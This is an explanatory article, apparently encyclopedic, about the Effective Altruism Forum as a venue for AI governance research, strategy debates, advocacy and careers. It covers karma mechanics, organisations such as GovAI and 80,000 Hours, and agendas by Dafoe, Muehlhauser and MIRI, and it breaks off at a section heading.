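# The Effective Altruism Forum as a venue for AI governance research and careers

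## What the Forum is and who writes about AI governance there

The Effective Altruism Forum is a public website where people discuss how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement, runs the site. Researchers, funders and career advisers have written about AI governance there since 2017.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. They compare problems before choosing a charity or a job, and they tend to favour large problems that few people work on. Many also hold longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists rank existential risks (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) above most other problems, because everyone who might have lived afterwards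 would lose too.

The movement took an interest in advanced AI as a possible source of such a risk. Some members worked on the technical problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Others reasoned that a technical solution helps only if the companies and governments building AI adopt it, and that competition may discourage them from doing so. This second group's subject is AI governance, which means the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. The entry at the top of the EA Forum's *AI governance* page focuses more narrowly on what can help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its two examples are global coordination on regulating AI development and incentives for companies to be more cautious in their research.

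### How the site works

Anyone may open an account and post. Lizka Vaintrob, in *Guide to norms on the Forum*, told users that they need no expertise or accreditation, and that sharing a rough idea is better than not sharing it. Moderators review each new user's first post or comment. Under the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), they put most non-spam posts on the front page, move a minority to the author's "personal blog", which the default front page omits, and ban obvious spammers. Later posts go up without this review, though moderators may move weak or off-topic ones afterwards. Since July 2026, software has also scanned every post and labelled those that seem to contain much AI-written text.

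The Forum does not require peer review, so nobody has to test an argument, a survey method or a cost estimate before readers see it. Some posts summarise peer-reviewed papers, and authors often show drafts to colleagues, but readers have to find out case by case whether anyone has reviewed the work.

Posts are sorted after publication by karma, the sum of readers' votes, with some users' votes counting for more. For example, a post with one ordinary upvote (+1), three strong upvotes worth 2 each and one downvote (−1) has a score of 6. The weight of a strong vote rises roughly with the logarithm of the voter's own karma, so a long-standing user's strong vote outweighs a newcomer's, but each further increase in weight takes far more karma than the last. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which affects neither the author's karma nor the order in which comments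 appear. Gertler (2018), in *What's Changing With the New Forum?*, described the karma system as new to that year's relaunch, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the score of a 2017 post with that of a 2023 one.

The traditional front page ranks posts by karma and recency. By default, it also pushes down posts about the EA community, as CEA staff explained in *Follow and filter topics*. Users tag posts by topic, and logged-in readers can choose to see more or less of a topic. Readers can also vote on how relevant a tag is to a post, and those votes set the default order of posts on the topic's page. A post on chip export controls can therefore drop off the front page within days but remain easy to find under "AI governance" for years.

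Many entries under that tag are linkposts, which link to a text published elsewhere and often summarise it, or cross-posts, which copy the whole text. *Link-posting is an act of community service* explains that anyone may linkpost another person's work without asking, but should get permission before copying it in full. The name at the top of an entry is therefore sometimes a reader's rather than the researcher's. For example, when the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a survey of expert opinion on safety practices in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman, a prolific linkposter, put it under the tag.

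### What people post

The tag page mixes material that an academic field would spread over journals, job boards, newspapers and campaign mailing lists.

| Kind of post | Example | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Markus Anderljung, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* | June 2021 | 102 | 5 |
| Report summary | Cullen O'Keefe, *The Windfall Clause* | February 2020 | 54 | 21 |
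| Career guide | *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, from a throwaway account | May 2020 | 83 | 1 |
| Job notice | Rethink Priorities, post for a compute governance researcher | June 2023 | 36 | 2 |
| News link | *Financial Times* story on Google's $300 million investment in Anthropic | February 2023 | 155 | 5 |
| Call to action | Holly Elmore, appeal to Americans to call their senators about AI preemption | May 2025 | 168 | 20 |
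| Essay | Haydn Belfield, *Are you really in a race?* | May 2022 | 489 | 44 |

(The windfall clause is a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits. Preemption here means a federal law that would override the states' own AI laws.)

On this evidence, karma is a poor guide to research quality. The news link takes about a minute to read and got 50% more karma than Anderljung's list of research ideas. In the guide, Vaintrob asks people to vote for what they think others would find useful to read, and news of a large investment may well qualify. Comments are also a weak substitute for peer review. The windfall clause drew a real discussion, but several research and career posts under the tag have no comments, including a 2020 account of how the field's largest funder had been spending its money.

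### The organisations behind the posts

Four organisations recur under the tag, and they use the Forum differently.

GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that has since closed. GovAI's founder, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, wrote one of the tag's most upvoted posts in 2020. In the organisation's annual report for 2021, published as a single Forum post, the new acting director, Ben Garfinkel, told supporters that GovAI had left Oxford, become a nonprofit and raised $3.8 million. Dafoe had become president, and a new advisory board included the philosopher Toby Ord and the policy researcher Helen Toner. Garfinkel thanked the funders by name, invited applications for research fellowships, and said that GovAI would later advertise a chief of staff position and probably a research management role. He also mentioned plans for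 an annual conference and research prizes.

The report also lists about thirty publications from the year, which appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Security Studies* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, as preprints, or as GovAI's own reports. It lists three Forum posts near the end, alongside talks, podcasts and an online course. GovAI, then, used the Forum to reach a particular readership and published most of its research elsewhere.

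In the comments, one reader asked about an unfamiliar name among the donors and pointed out that GovAI's web page on conflicts of interest looked out of date. GovAI replied that the donor preferred anonymity, which was not in the original grant letter, and removed the name from the report. The reader then edited it out of the question. GovAI confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit with money from outside the AI industry. A journal referee would be unlikely to have raised the point, but later readers cannot check GovAI's answer.

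Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that works across several EA causes. Its AI governance staff published on the Forum and hired through it. In March 2023 Michael Aird posted a survey on intermediate goals (aims more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular policy), and three months later Aird posted the job notice in the table. The job was in compute governance, which means using control over AI chips and data centres to influence AI development. The team later became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a separate think tank, so some of the older posts credited to Rethink Priorities are the institute's early work.

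80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked long-term AI policy among its "priority paths", the careers it considers most promising. Its Forum posts mostly direct readers to its own guides and podcast. They include a two-minute read from January 2019 that points to its case for building expertise in US AI policy, an interview on compute governance from June 2023, and *The US AI policy landscape* from February 2026, on where to work for the biggest impact. Each of the three scored a modest 33 to 37, probably because the main audience is on another website.

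Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of longtermist AI governance work in the period covered here. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking in the area, posted a personal view of the field in July 2021 and, four days later, an invitation to apply for the organisation's new technology policy fellowship. Other Open Philanthropy texts appear under the tag as linkposts by Aaron Gertler and Vaintrob, who have both worked on the Forum.

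Several of these organizations have financial ties to the site. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CEA more than $34.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* page. It also funded GovAI. When GovAI left Oxford, CEA became its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without a charity of its own. A researcher who read a GovAI post on CEA's website and then won a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy would have trouble separating the influence of the three organizations.

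### The host community and AI since 2025

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety has grown into a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety student groups often displace EA groups on university campuses. Some people conclude that EA has done its job and can fade, while others want it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill argues that EA should instead keep its existing causes and also take on the wider transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. The neglected subjects he lists include AI-enabled coups, the legal rights of AI systems, mass persuasion and the governance of space.

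Most of those are governance questions in the ordinary sense. MacAskill thinks one more person working on them generally does more good than one more in technical safety or safety-related governance, because few people work on them and few programmes train people to do so. He concedes that few organisations exist to hire such people either. The case doesn't depend heavily on longtermism, since a common-sense concern for the next few generations is nearly enough to support it if the change comes within a decade or so.

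MacAskill calls the Forum "pretty underwhelming nowadays" and would send an author who wants serious engagement to LessWrong, a neighbouring site on reasoning and AI. Plenty of EA-style analysis still goes on, but in person, in private Slack channels and in shared documents. MacAskill thinks the problem reinforces itself, because strong writers avoid a site that looks dull and their absence makes it duller. He wants experienced people to post again and the Forum to become a usual place to discuss preparing for AGI. Nick Laing, a regular commenter, objected that a movement should also be judged by what its members get done, and pointed to record fundraising for global health. MacAskill answered that his essay addressed one problem and was not an overall assessment, and that priorities chosen before such rapid change are unlikely to stay right through it.

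CEA still owns the site. CEA was a project of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity, until it announced that it would become independent. Sarah Cheng (2026) reported in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that the site's staff had shrunk from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two during 2025 and little more than one and a half in 2026, and that use of the site was well down from its peak. By June 2026, the site had less than one full-time engineer, according to CEA's *EA Forum Update*, which also announced a gradual rebuild of the software.

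Cheng ran the Forum for about two years, then handed it to Toby Tremlett and left for 80,000 Hours. CEA had focused mainly on growth in 2025, and it measures growth in talent through people's careers. Cheng thought this was a poor fit for the Forum and preferred to treat it as a place for ideas, with a steadier stream of good posts from a small group of strong contributors.

The first large step in that direction came in July, when *The Featured Page* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a homepage of posts that moderators choose because they could change how an impartial altruist uses money or time, including their career. Posts above 100 karma also qualify, except for community posts, announcements, organisation updates and appeals to take action. An argument about which policy jobs matter most could therefore appear there. Unless a moderator made an exception, the page would exclude bare job notices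 and Elmore's appeal about the senators, even though the appeal has 168 karma. One commenter objected that the page would give popular posts still more readers and leave useful obscure ones unread. Tremlett told another user that a niche post with few votes now had a better chance of being seen, because a moderator could select it before it dropped out of view. Tremlett has since made the page permanent, and the old front page is still available one click away.

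## Research agendas and strategy posts

Much of the strategic writing on the Forum is about what people worried about advanced AI should do now, when nobody knows how it will develop. Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, gave an early and broad answer in *AI governance: opportunity and theory of impact*, posted on 17 September 2020. The Forum's *AI governance* page still lists it as further reading.

### Dafoe's case for a broad field

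Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists, many of whom came to the subject through what he called the superintelligence perspective. On this view, the main danger comes from one or a few AI agents far more capable than any human. If developers race to build such an agent, each has a reason to cut corners on safety, and the winner must then settle who controls it and who shares the proceeds. Dafoe thought this view important but incomplete, and added two others. In the ecology perspective, many kinds of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, collectively come to exceed human abilities without any one taking over. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can shift military power, make surveillance cheaper and reduce workers' share of income.

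The last two perspectives also consider harms that are hard to blame on anyone. People usually sort AI risks into misuse, where someone acts unethically, and accidents, which a developer could have foreseen or prevented. Dafoe added structural risk, his term for harm that arises from how a technology changes everyone's situation. The combustion engine brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, none of which resulted from an engineer's negligence. Likewise, if AI analysis of satellite images and undersea sensors made nuclear forces easier to find, a first strike could become more tempting even if every system worked as intended.

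Someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. Addressing structural risk also requires economists, lawyers and security scholars. Dafoe was unsure which dynamics would matter most, so he wanted a portfolio of work across them. He hoped the field would become a metropolis, densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an island.

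Dafoe also proposed an "asset-decision model" of how research does good. Researchers produce assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights, competent advisers and credibility. These assets later help a chief executive, general or head of state make an important decision well. Under the "product model", the asset that counts is the answer to the research question, as with a vaccine. Under the "field-building model", most of the value comes from benefits to the researchers and their field, such as expertise, authority, contacts, and training and jobs for junior people. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the research product. For technical AI safety, he put more of the value in the product, though still less than half.

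Dafoe gave no data for the 80% figure. He did not say how he measured value or divide the figure among the various assets, so readers cannot recalculate it. It also suited an organisation like GovAI, which developed researchers as well as publishing papers. The history of nuclear weapons provides better support for the underlying idea. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempt to establish that control in 1945–46 depended on espionage, Soviet-American bargaining and the people who drafted and presented the American plan, which nobody could have predicted decades earlier. Dafoe concluded that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that people who had practised drafting one would be useful when the time came. He still advised most researchers to focus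 on writing good papers, since the other benefits come as by-products, and he expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became clearer and more urgent.

Readers pressed Dafoe on competition. One pointed out that it often improves safety, because carmakers advertise safe cars and buyers pay extra for them. This reader thought AI was different because of externalities, the costs that an unsafe system imposes on people who neither built it nor bought it. Dafoe replied that he meant the developer's own safety, and maybe the world's, excluding any safety that also helps to win the contest. He defined competitive pressure as the extra chance of winning that a developer gets from extra investment, holding the rival's investment fixed. If p(x, y) is the chance of winning for a developer who invests x against a rival's y, the pressure is ∂p/∂x. It is about zero in a lottery or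 when one side is hopelessly behind, and can be high when two rivals are neck and neck. High pressure draws effort away from everything else the developer values. Externalities make this worse, but Dafoe thought it could happen even when the racers endanger only themselves. Both sides therefore expected too little safety in a close race to build a system that endangers outsiders, but they disagreed about a system that endangers only its makers and customers.

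Another reader could not see what held the field together, since advising a government project to build superintelligence seems to require different knowledge from reducing the inequality caused by ordinary AI. The reader asked whether "AI governance" just meant all the non-technical work on AI risk. A commenter who had defended the broad category liked that definition but conceded that negative definitions aren't very satisfying. The commenter suggested instead defining the field as the descriptive study of the institutions that shape the incentives of AI's developers and users, together with the normative study of how humanity should handle the transition, and expected subfields to form with time. The reader accepted the term as a convenient label but remained unconvinced that any positive definition would cover the same set of work.

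### Which goals to pursue

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021) wrote that the funder Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in this area. He blamed three bottlenecks. Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the skills for AI governance. The field lacked strategic clarity about which intermediate goals would make good outcomes from AI more likely. And it was hard to design projects that would provide this clarity if the people doing them did not think as longtermists.

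These problems reinforce each other. With clear goals, Open Philanthropy could have paid any competent person to pursue them, longtermist or not. To find those goals, it needed either longtermist researchers, who were scarce, or projects it could hand to others, which were hard to specify. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, and reported that they disagreed on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years before, perhaps because there were more veterans. He was well placed to know, but he did not report how many people held each view.

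In a footnote, Muehlhauser shows how he estimated that there are "a few thousand" longtermists in the world. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 40% named the long-term future as their top cause. Another Forum post had put the number of active effective altruists at about 6,500, and 40% of 6,500 is 2,600. The calculation treats survey respondents as typical of the whole movement and leaves out longtermists who don't belong to it. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the result could be too high or too low, and checked it with one of the survey's researchers. An error of a factor of two would barely affect his argument, because he was comparing longtermists with much larger groups, such as the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States.

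Since nobody could say which projects were best, Muehlhauser advised people to choose work partly for what it would teach them about themselves and for the career capital. They could spend years earning credibility in government or industry to prepare for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. He guessed that if such a period came before 2100, it would probably start between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He did not argue for these dates. If it started in 2025, a reader who began preparing in 2021 would have four years. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and security officials in the US, China and a few other places, by AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps by some chip firms.

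He was more discouraging about research into strategy itself. Several people, including him, had tried it without clearly improving matters. He thought newcomers should usually study widely, talk to veterans and work in a government or leading AI lab before attempting it, or else take a narrow question from someone with that experience.

A commenter who had worked on long-term planning with governments disagreed, saying that almost nobody had tried. Several research organisations had told the commenter that nobody was listing plausible goals, running scenario exercises or comparing options. The commenter had also found it fairly easy to identify a good goal and derive policies from it. The goal was that the people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make decisions when it matters, and the policies included clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

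Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work had been done in private, but that it usually persuaded only people who already leaned towards its conclusions. Even the commenter's goal lacked consensus, more because some people doubted it would be decisive than because they thought it harmful. The two may have meant different things by progress, since the commenter wanted plausible goals written down and Muehlhauser wanted goals that would convince sceptical colleagues. Readers could not judge the quality of the private attempts, which is a reason to make more of them public, as the commenter asked.

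### Maps of the field

The next attempts mapped the field. Sam Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) arranges it along a spectrum that begins with strategy researchers, who look for high-level goals, and tactics researchers, who look for plans to achieve them. Policy developers then turn a plan into a precise request, advocates press for it, and civil servants or companies put it into practice. Clarke places field-building outside this sequence.

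The windfall clause shows how the steps connect. Strategy researchers might conclude that AI companies race partly because the winner keeps enormous profits, and that weakening this incentive is worthwhile. The clause, a promise to share those profits, is a plan for doing so, and Clarke classed it as tactics research. Policy developers would have to settle what level of profit triggers payment and who receives the money. Advocates would work out who should approach which executive, and when. Implementation would mean a company signing the promise and eventually paying. Clarke noted that later steps can also inform earlier ones, since an advocate who hears why executives refuse can ask the drafters to revise the clause. One reader doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone through every step, and asked for case studies from climate or nuclear policy.

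Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects, a count that leaves out people who did such work for other reasons. A commenter pointed out, and Clarke agreed, that very few staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank on Clarke's list, shared this concern, and that only a minority did at DeepMind and OpenAI.

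The post also clearly shows ideas passing between Forum authors. Clarke took the terms "strategic clarity" and "crunch time" from Muehlhauser and the two models of research from Dafoe, and credited them both. But some of the vocabulary first came from organisations. Dafoe took his definition of AI governance from GovAI's research agenda, and Clarke took one from Open Philanthropy.

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists fifteen outlooks, the last a placeholder for any missing from the list. A "partisan" would choose one developer and help it win the race safely. A "coalitional" thinker would set up a joint programme to prevent the race. Supporters of "containing" want countries to delay transformative AI or never build it.

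One reader identified with ten of the fifteen and thought the field should do more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture made sense under uncertainty, but warned that some of the actions conflict. For example, a person who wants rules written for future AI would talk openly to officials about AGI, while some of those quietly building influence would rather nobody did. Maas's second post, *Components of Strategic Clarity*, defines clarity as having a grounded account of the problem and a roadmap. Consensus means that almost everyone shares the same one. Coherence means only that different groups' efforts do not badly damage each other, and a field might manage with several clear strategies and coherence between them. The full comparison did not appear on the Forum as scheduled. When a reader noticed that the sequence had stopped after the second post, Maas replied that the rest would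 probably appear as a long report.

### Polling the experts

Open Philanthropy funded a more systematic look at opinion, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which appears on both the Forum and Rethink Priorities' own website. The survey cites Muehlhauser's complaint about the lack of strategic clarity as its reason. In October and November 2022, the team wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied.

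The team asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. It then asked how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what other goals they would add. To show how specific an intermediate goal should be, the team gave examples from global health, such as developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. The last two questions asked about the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and the likely date of transformative AI.

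Rethink Priorities used the Forum more to announce the survey than to discuss its findings. The public post gives the survey's design and the number of responses, but none of the answers. Readers originally had to request access to a folder holding the summary. When one asked why, a team member pointed to an explanation in the report and said that the team had granted every request, generally within a day. The team later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because its view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because it had apparently reached the limit on how many people could be given access individually. It kept its rules on passing the information on.

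A full set of results would still describe the opinions of people whom the team had picked as insiders. In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that a survey is the wrong way to identify valuable goals. The commenter said researchers should instead start from the outcome they want, such as not dying, work backwards to what would bring it about, look for the main obstacles and let others criticize the result. The commenter acknowledged that surveys help people learn what their colleagues believe. That is useful in a field where Muehlhauser had to rely on hundreds of hours of conversation, but it gives a funder no reason to think the majority is right.

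Rethink Priorities' former AI team, now the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has since done something closer to what the commenter wanted. IAPS's *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, published on its own site, explains how uncertainties such as the pace of AI progress lead people to different strategies, and which policies suit each. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of these strategies. Extending America's lead over China is less valuable to those who want to preserve an international balance of power.

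### Research or advocacy

In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* that much had changed in two years, and he was now ready to propose twelve policy goals that he thought would probably help. He believed that the US generally over-regulates, but he made an exception for AI because many of its own experts think it could cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy published the list on its website, and Vaintrob linkposted it to the Forum.

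In the seven posts of *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, argued that the movement had done most of the abstract research it needed and should now pay for lobbying. Green-Lowe went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The list of names is not public. Green-Lowe left out CAIP's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

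Green-Lowe argued that the ratio matters because research changes policy only through other people. A theorist helps someone comment on a proposal, which helps someone draft a bill, which helps an advocate persuade a legislator. On this reasoning, a researcher who supports 56 advocates has to make each about 1.8% more effective to do as much good as a 57th advocate would. With a thousand advocates, 0.1% would be enough. The argument holds if the field already knows what to ask for, but otherwise an extra advocate may push for something useless or harmful, as Muehlhauser worried in 2021.

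*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in the series, addresses that worry. Green-Lowe argued that requiring a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before a company releases a billion-dollar model is clearly better than requiring nothing. CAIP's proposals would cost about $60 million a year in public spending and $1 billion across the industry. Green-Lowe compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, valued at $1 million each, for an expected benefit of $1 trillion. The comparison depends on the 0.1% figure, which is an assumption. Green-Lowe also cited the time needed to put rules in place. A bill with massive support in May 2025 might produce working rules by October 2027, but building that support from scratch could push the date to 2030.

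The series also ran on LessWrong, where readers raised the risk of backlash. One thought that safety advocates had won over the Biden administration and thereby turned Republicans against a previously neutral cause. Green-Lowe blamed the use of an executive order, which needs no votes from the other party, and said that advocates should always find sponsors in both parties. The same reader suspected that strict rules would shift investment abroad even if the companies stayed. Green-Lowe accepted that avoiding catastrophe might mean losing some American influence. Another reader preferred to fund technical safety research, since companies would adopt a cheap solution without being lobbied, but changed their mind after learning that Green-Lowe wanted to take money only from governance research. CAIP later closed, and a Forum post about the closure, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*,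 repeated the complaint that most governance research stops several steps short of anything a policymaker could use.

In the same month, Barnett and Scher (2025) published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda listing about 400 open questions for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that turned from technical research towards policy in 2023. The agenda groups the questions by four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rates each response for four dangers.

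| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt: countries build the means to stop frontier AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project: Washington races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage: rivals deter each other from advancing | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

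(Lock-in means that harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.)

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They appear to describe each scenario once it is in place, so the favourable top row is little evidence of how likely countries are to get there, and Barnett and Scher call that option difficult to implement. The agenda is most useful for separating the ability to halt AI from the decision to halt it. People who disagree about whether AI will escape human control might still want governments to be able to stop its development in an emergency. The off switch may therefore be the kind of intermediate goal that Muehlhauser could not find in 2021.

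MIRI and Green-Lowe disagree less than the 400 questions suggest. Many of the questions are practical, such as which computers inspectors would have to monitor after a halt and how they would detect cheating, and answers would help someone draft a treaty. On its *Technical Governance* page, MIRI now describes its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through talks with policymakers. The page also includes a proposed international agreement.

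The Forum was a minor outlet for the agenda. MIRI (2025) announced it on its own blog on 1 May and posted an edited executive summary to the Forum four days later. The only comment on the Forum post is a summary that the site's staff generated automatically. On MIRI's LessWrong copy, at least one reader suggested that chipmakers could pause without waiting for regulation.

The strategic argument has continued in 2026, with a prominent example on LessWrong. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts two plans. Under Plan A, people work for a global pause on AI, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, which applies if that fails, the companies that take safety seriously stay ahead of the rest, then use their lead to do safety research at the last possible moment. Alexander says that until about 2023 most of the AI safety community thought a pause unlikely and prepared for Plan C, and that the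 public reaction to ChatGPT rightly made Plan A look more achievable. Some now want safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if their rivals carry on. Alexander objects that this would give up the lead that Plan C depends on, while making a global pause little or no more likely. Maas had warned about this kind of clash between strategies four years earlier.

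## Career guides, fellowships and job notices

Career advisers on the Forum had the same problem as the strategists, because it was hard to say which jobs would help if nobody knew which goals would. Carrick Flynn gave an early answer in September 2017, when he thought that most people should prepare and wait. Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford centre where GovAI began, for more than a year.

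### Flynn's bottleneck

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) argued that people who lobby a government need strategy research to know what to ask for, and that researchers need questions clear enough to study. Flynn argued that the questions about advanced AI were still too vague and too entangled with one another.

The field therefore needed what Flynn called disentanglement research, a "squishy made-up term" for separating ideas and questions in an area without settled concepts or methods. Ben Garfinkel, who later ran GovAI, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or suddenly become better than humans at nearly everything. With a good list of such scenarios, researchers could begin to work out which ones a given policy would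 help in.

Flynn had tried this kind of work and failed, and knew of no good way to recognise talent for it except past success. Flynn thought most policy work would have to wait until more people succeeded, because nobody knew whether to ask for tighter or looser intellectual property law, a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents. A mistake would also be hard to reverse, because it is difficult to lobby for a law and then get its opposite passed. Flynn saw only three safe requests to governments (fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races) and tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments.

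Flynn concluded that a large majority of those interested, including very talented people, could not yet contribute directly. He advised them to build career capital and seek influential posts, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act at short notice once the direction was clear. Four years later, Muehlhauser gave similar advice to prepare for a "crunch time".

Some of the colleagues who read Flynn's drafts doubted that disentanglement was so central. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left. If there were plenty, ordinary researchers could start at once. A commenter objected that waiting also has drawbacks, because people who care less about rigour and welfare will make recommendations in the meantime, and those who arrive early tend to keep their influence. On this view, the path dependence that Flynn gave as a reason to wait is also a reason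 to start. The commenter pointed out that China had already published a national AI strategy and that a Washington think tank was hiring for a new AI programme.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and events have mostly supported the commenter's view. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Brendan Bordelon's 2023 *Politico* article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In July 2021 Muehlhauser still found no strategic clarity, yet his employer was already recruiting people for government offices. Michael Dickens's later review for Rethink Priorities, *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, almost reverses Flynn's order, listing policy advocacy focused on implementation among the neglected kinds of work.

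The bottleneck did not hold policy work back, though Flynn could fairly reply that the post warned against acting before the strategy was clear, and that activity does not prove the policy is good. The career advice has held up better, since people who went into government in 2017 had several years' experience by the time legislators became interested in AI.

### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

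Flynn sent readers to 80,000 Hours for details, particularly to *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at FHI. The guide described four roles: research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting others. Research seemed the most valuable for the moment because there were few good proposals to advocate. Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing serious long-term research had only eight entries.

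By January 2019 the emphasis had moved to Washington. In its Forum post *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours said there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that "may one day" let them work on the most relevant policy. It had spoken to senior officials, federal employees and congressional staff, among others. It called the path high-risk and high-reward, and accepted that a whole career in it might achieve little. 80,000 Hours credits the full article to Niel Bowerman, whom it had recently hired as its specialist on AI policy careers.

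In 2021 the organisation still recommended both research and government, but warned that it had been very hard to enter research without quickly becoming one of roughly the top 30 people in the field. It said government could absorb hundreds. It advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning and meeting people, not pushing a particular proposal. It also still described a need for "disentanglement research", bringing the term Flynn had coined four years earlier to a much larger audience.

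In the 2023 version, published after the release of ChatGPT, 80,000 Hours listed six kinds of work, adding outside auditing of AI companies and international coordination, and treating industry and advocacy as separate categories. It said there was "no roadmap" and that many policy ideas still lacked a concrete proposal. Several experts had told it that much AI governance research might prove useless. It suggested that readers test their fit by doing independent research for about a month, and usually stop there unless they had received funding or encouraging feedback.

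80,000 Hours' current guide, *AI policy in the US government*, says that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. A regulator has to turn an idea into enforceable rules, and someone has to draft language that survives negotiation between agencies. The guide's recommended workplaces now include state governments, contractors and election campaigns.

The required background has changed along with the roles. In 2019 the ideal candidate was a thoughtful American who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. The current guide still treats such degrees as valuable, but gives political skill and relationships as much weight as expertise. It suggests that 20 to 30 informational coffee chats are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of work in Washington, and warns that a past donation to one party can rule a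 person out for jobs with the other. American citizenship remains an advantage, and most federal posts require it.

*The US AI policy landscape*, which names no individual author, gives the most detailed advice on where to work. 80,000 Hours published it on its own site in November 2025, according to a note on its *Working in US AI policy* (2019), and the Forum copy followed in February 2026. Its rules of thumb for Congress are that, other things being equal, jobs in the Senate matter more than jobs in the House, committee jobs more than jobs in a member's personal office, and jobs with the majority party more than jobs with the minority. It also advises beginners not to insist on AI work, because even an intern in Congress who mostly answers phones will learn how the place works and whom to know.

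The advice has become more urgent, though not consistently. On its own site, 80,000 Hours says that people who expect the key decisions within three to five years should prefer a short master's degree to a doctorate, and should look at fellowships and congressional jobs. But it thinks some investment in career capital is still often worthwhile, except for people who are highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027 or sooner. In 2019 it advised readers to build expertise for later, but it now assumes they have less time.

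Most of this advice reaches people through channels other than the Forum. The 80,000 Hours newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers, according to the organization's *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026).

Europeans have had less career guidance. When a reader of the 2019 post asked about careers in the EU, the reply was that more expertise there would be valuable, but that few if any of the top AI companies were based there apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside the EU because of Brexit. The reader was also told that British citizens might do better to concentrate on British policy. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, the anonymous guide of May 2020, links back to Flynn's post. Regional advice is needed because, as a commenter on a later post pointed out, a person well qualified to develop policy in London may be badly underqualified to do it in Washington.

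### From reader to applicant

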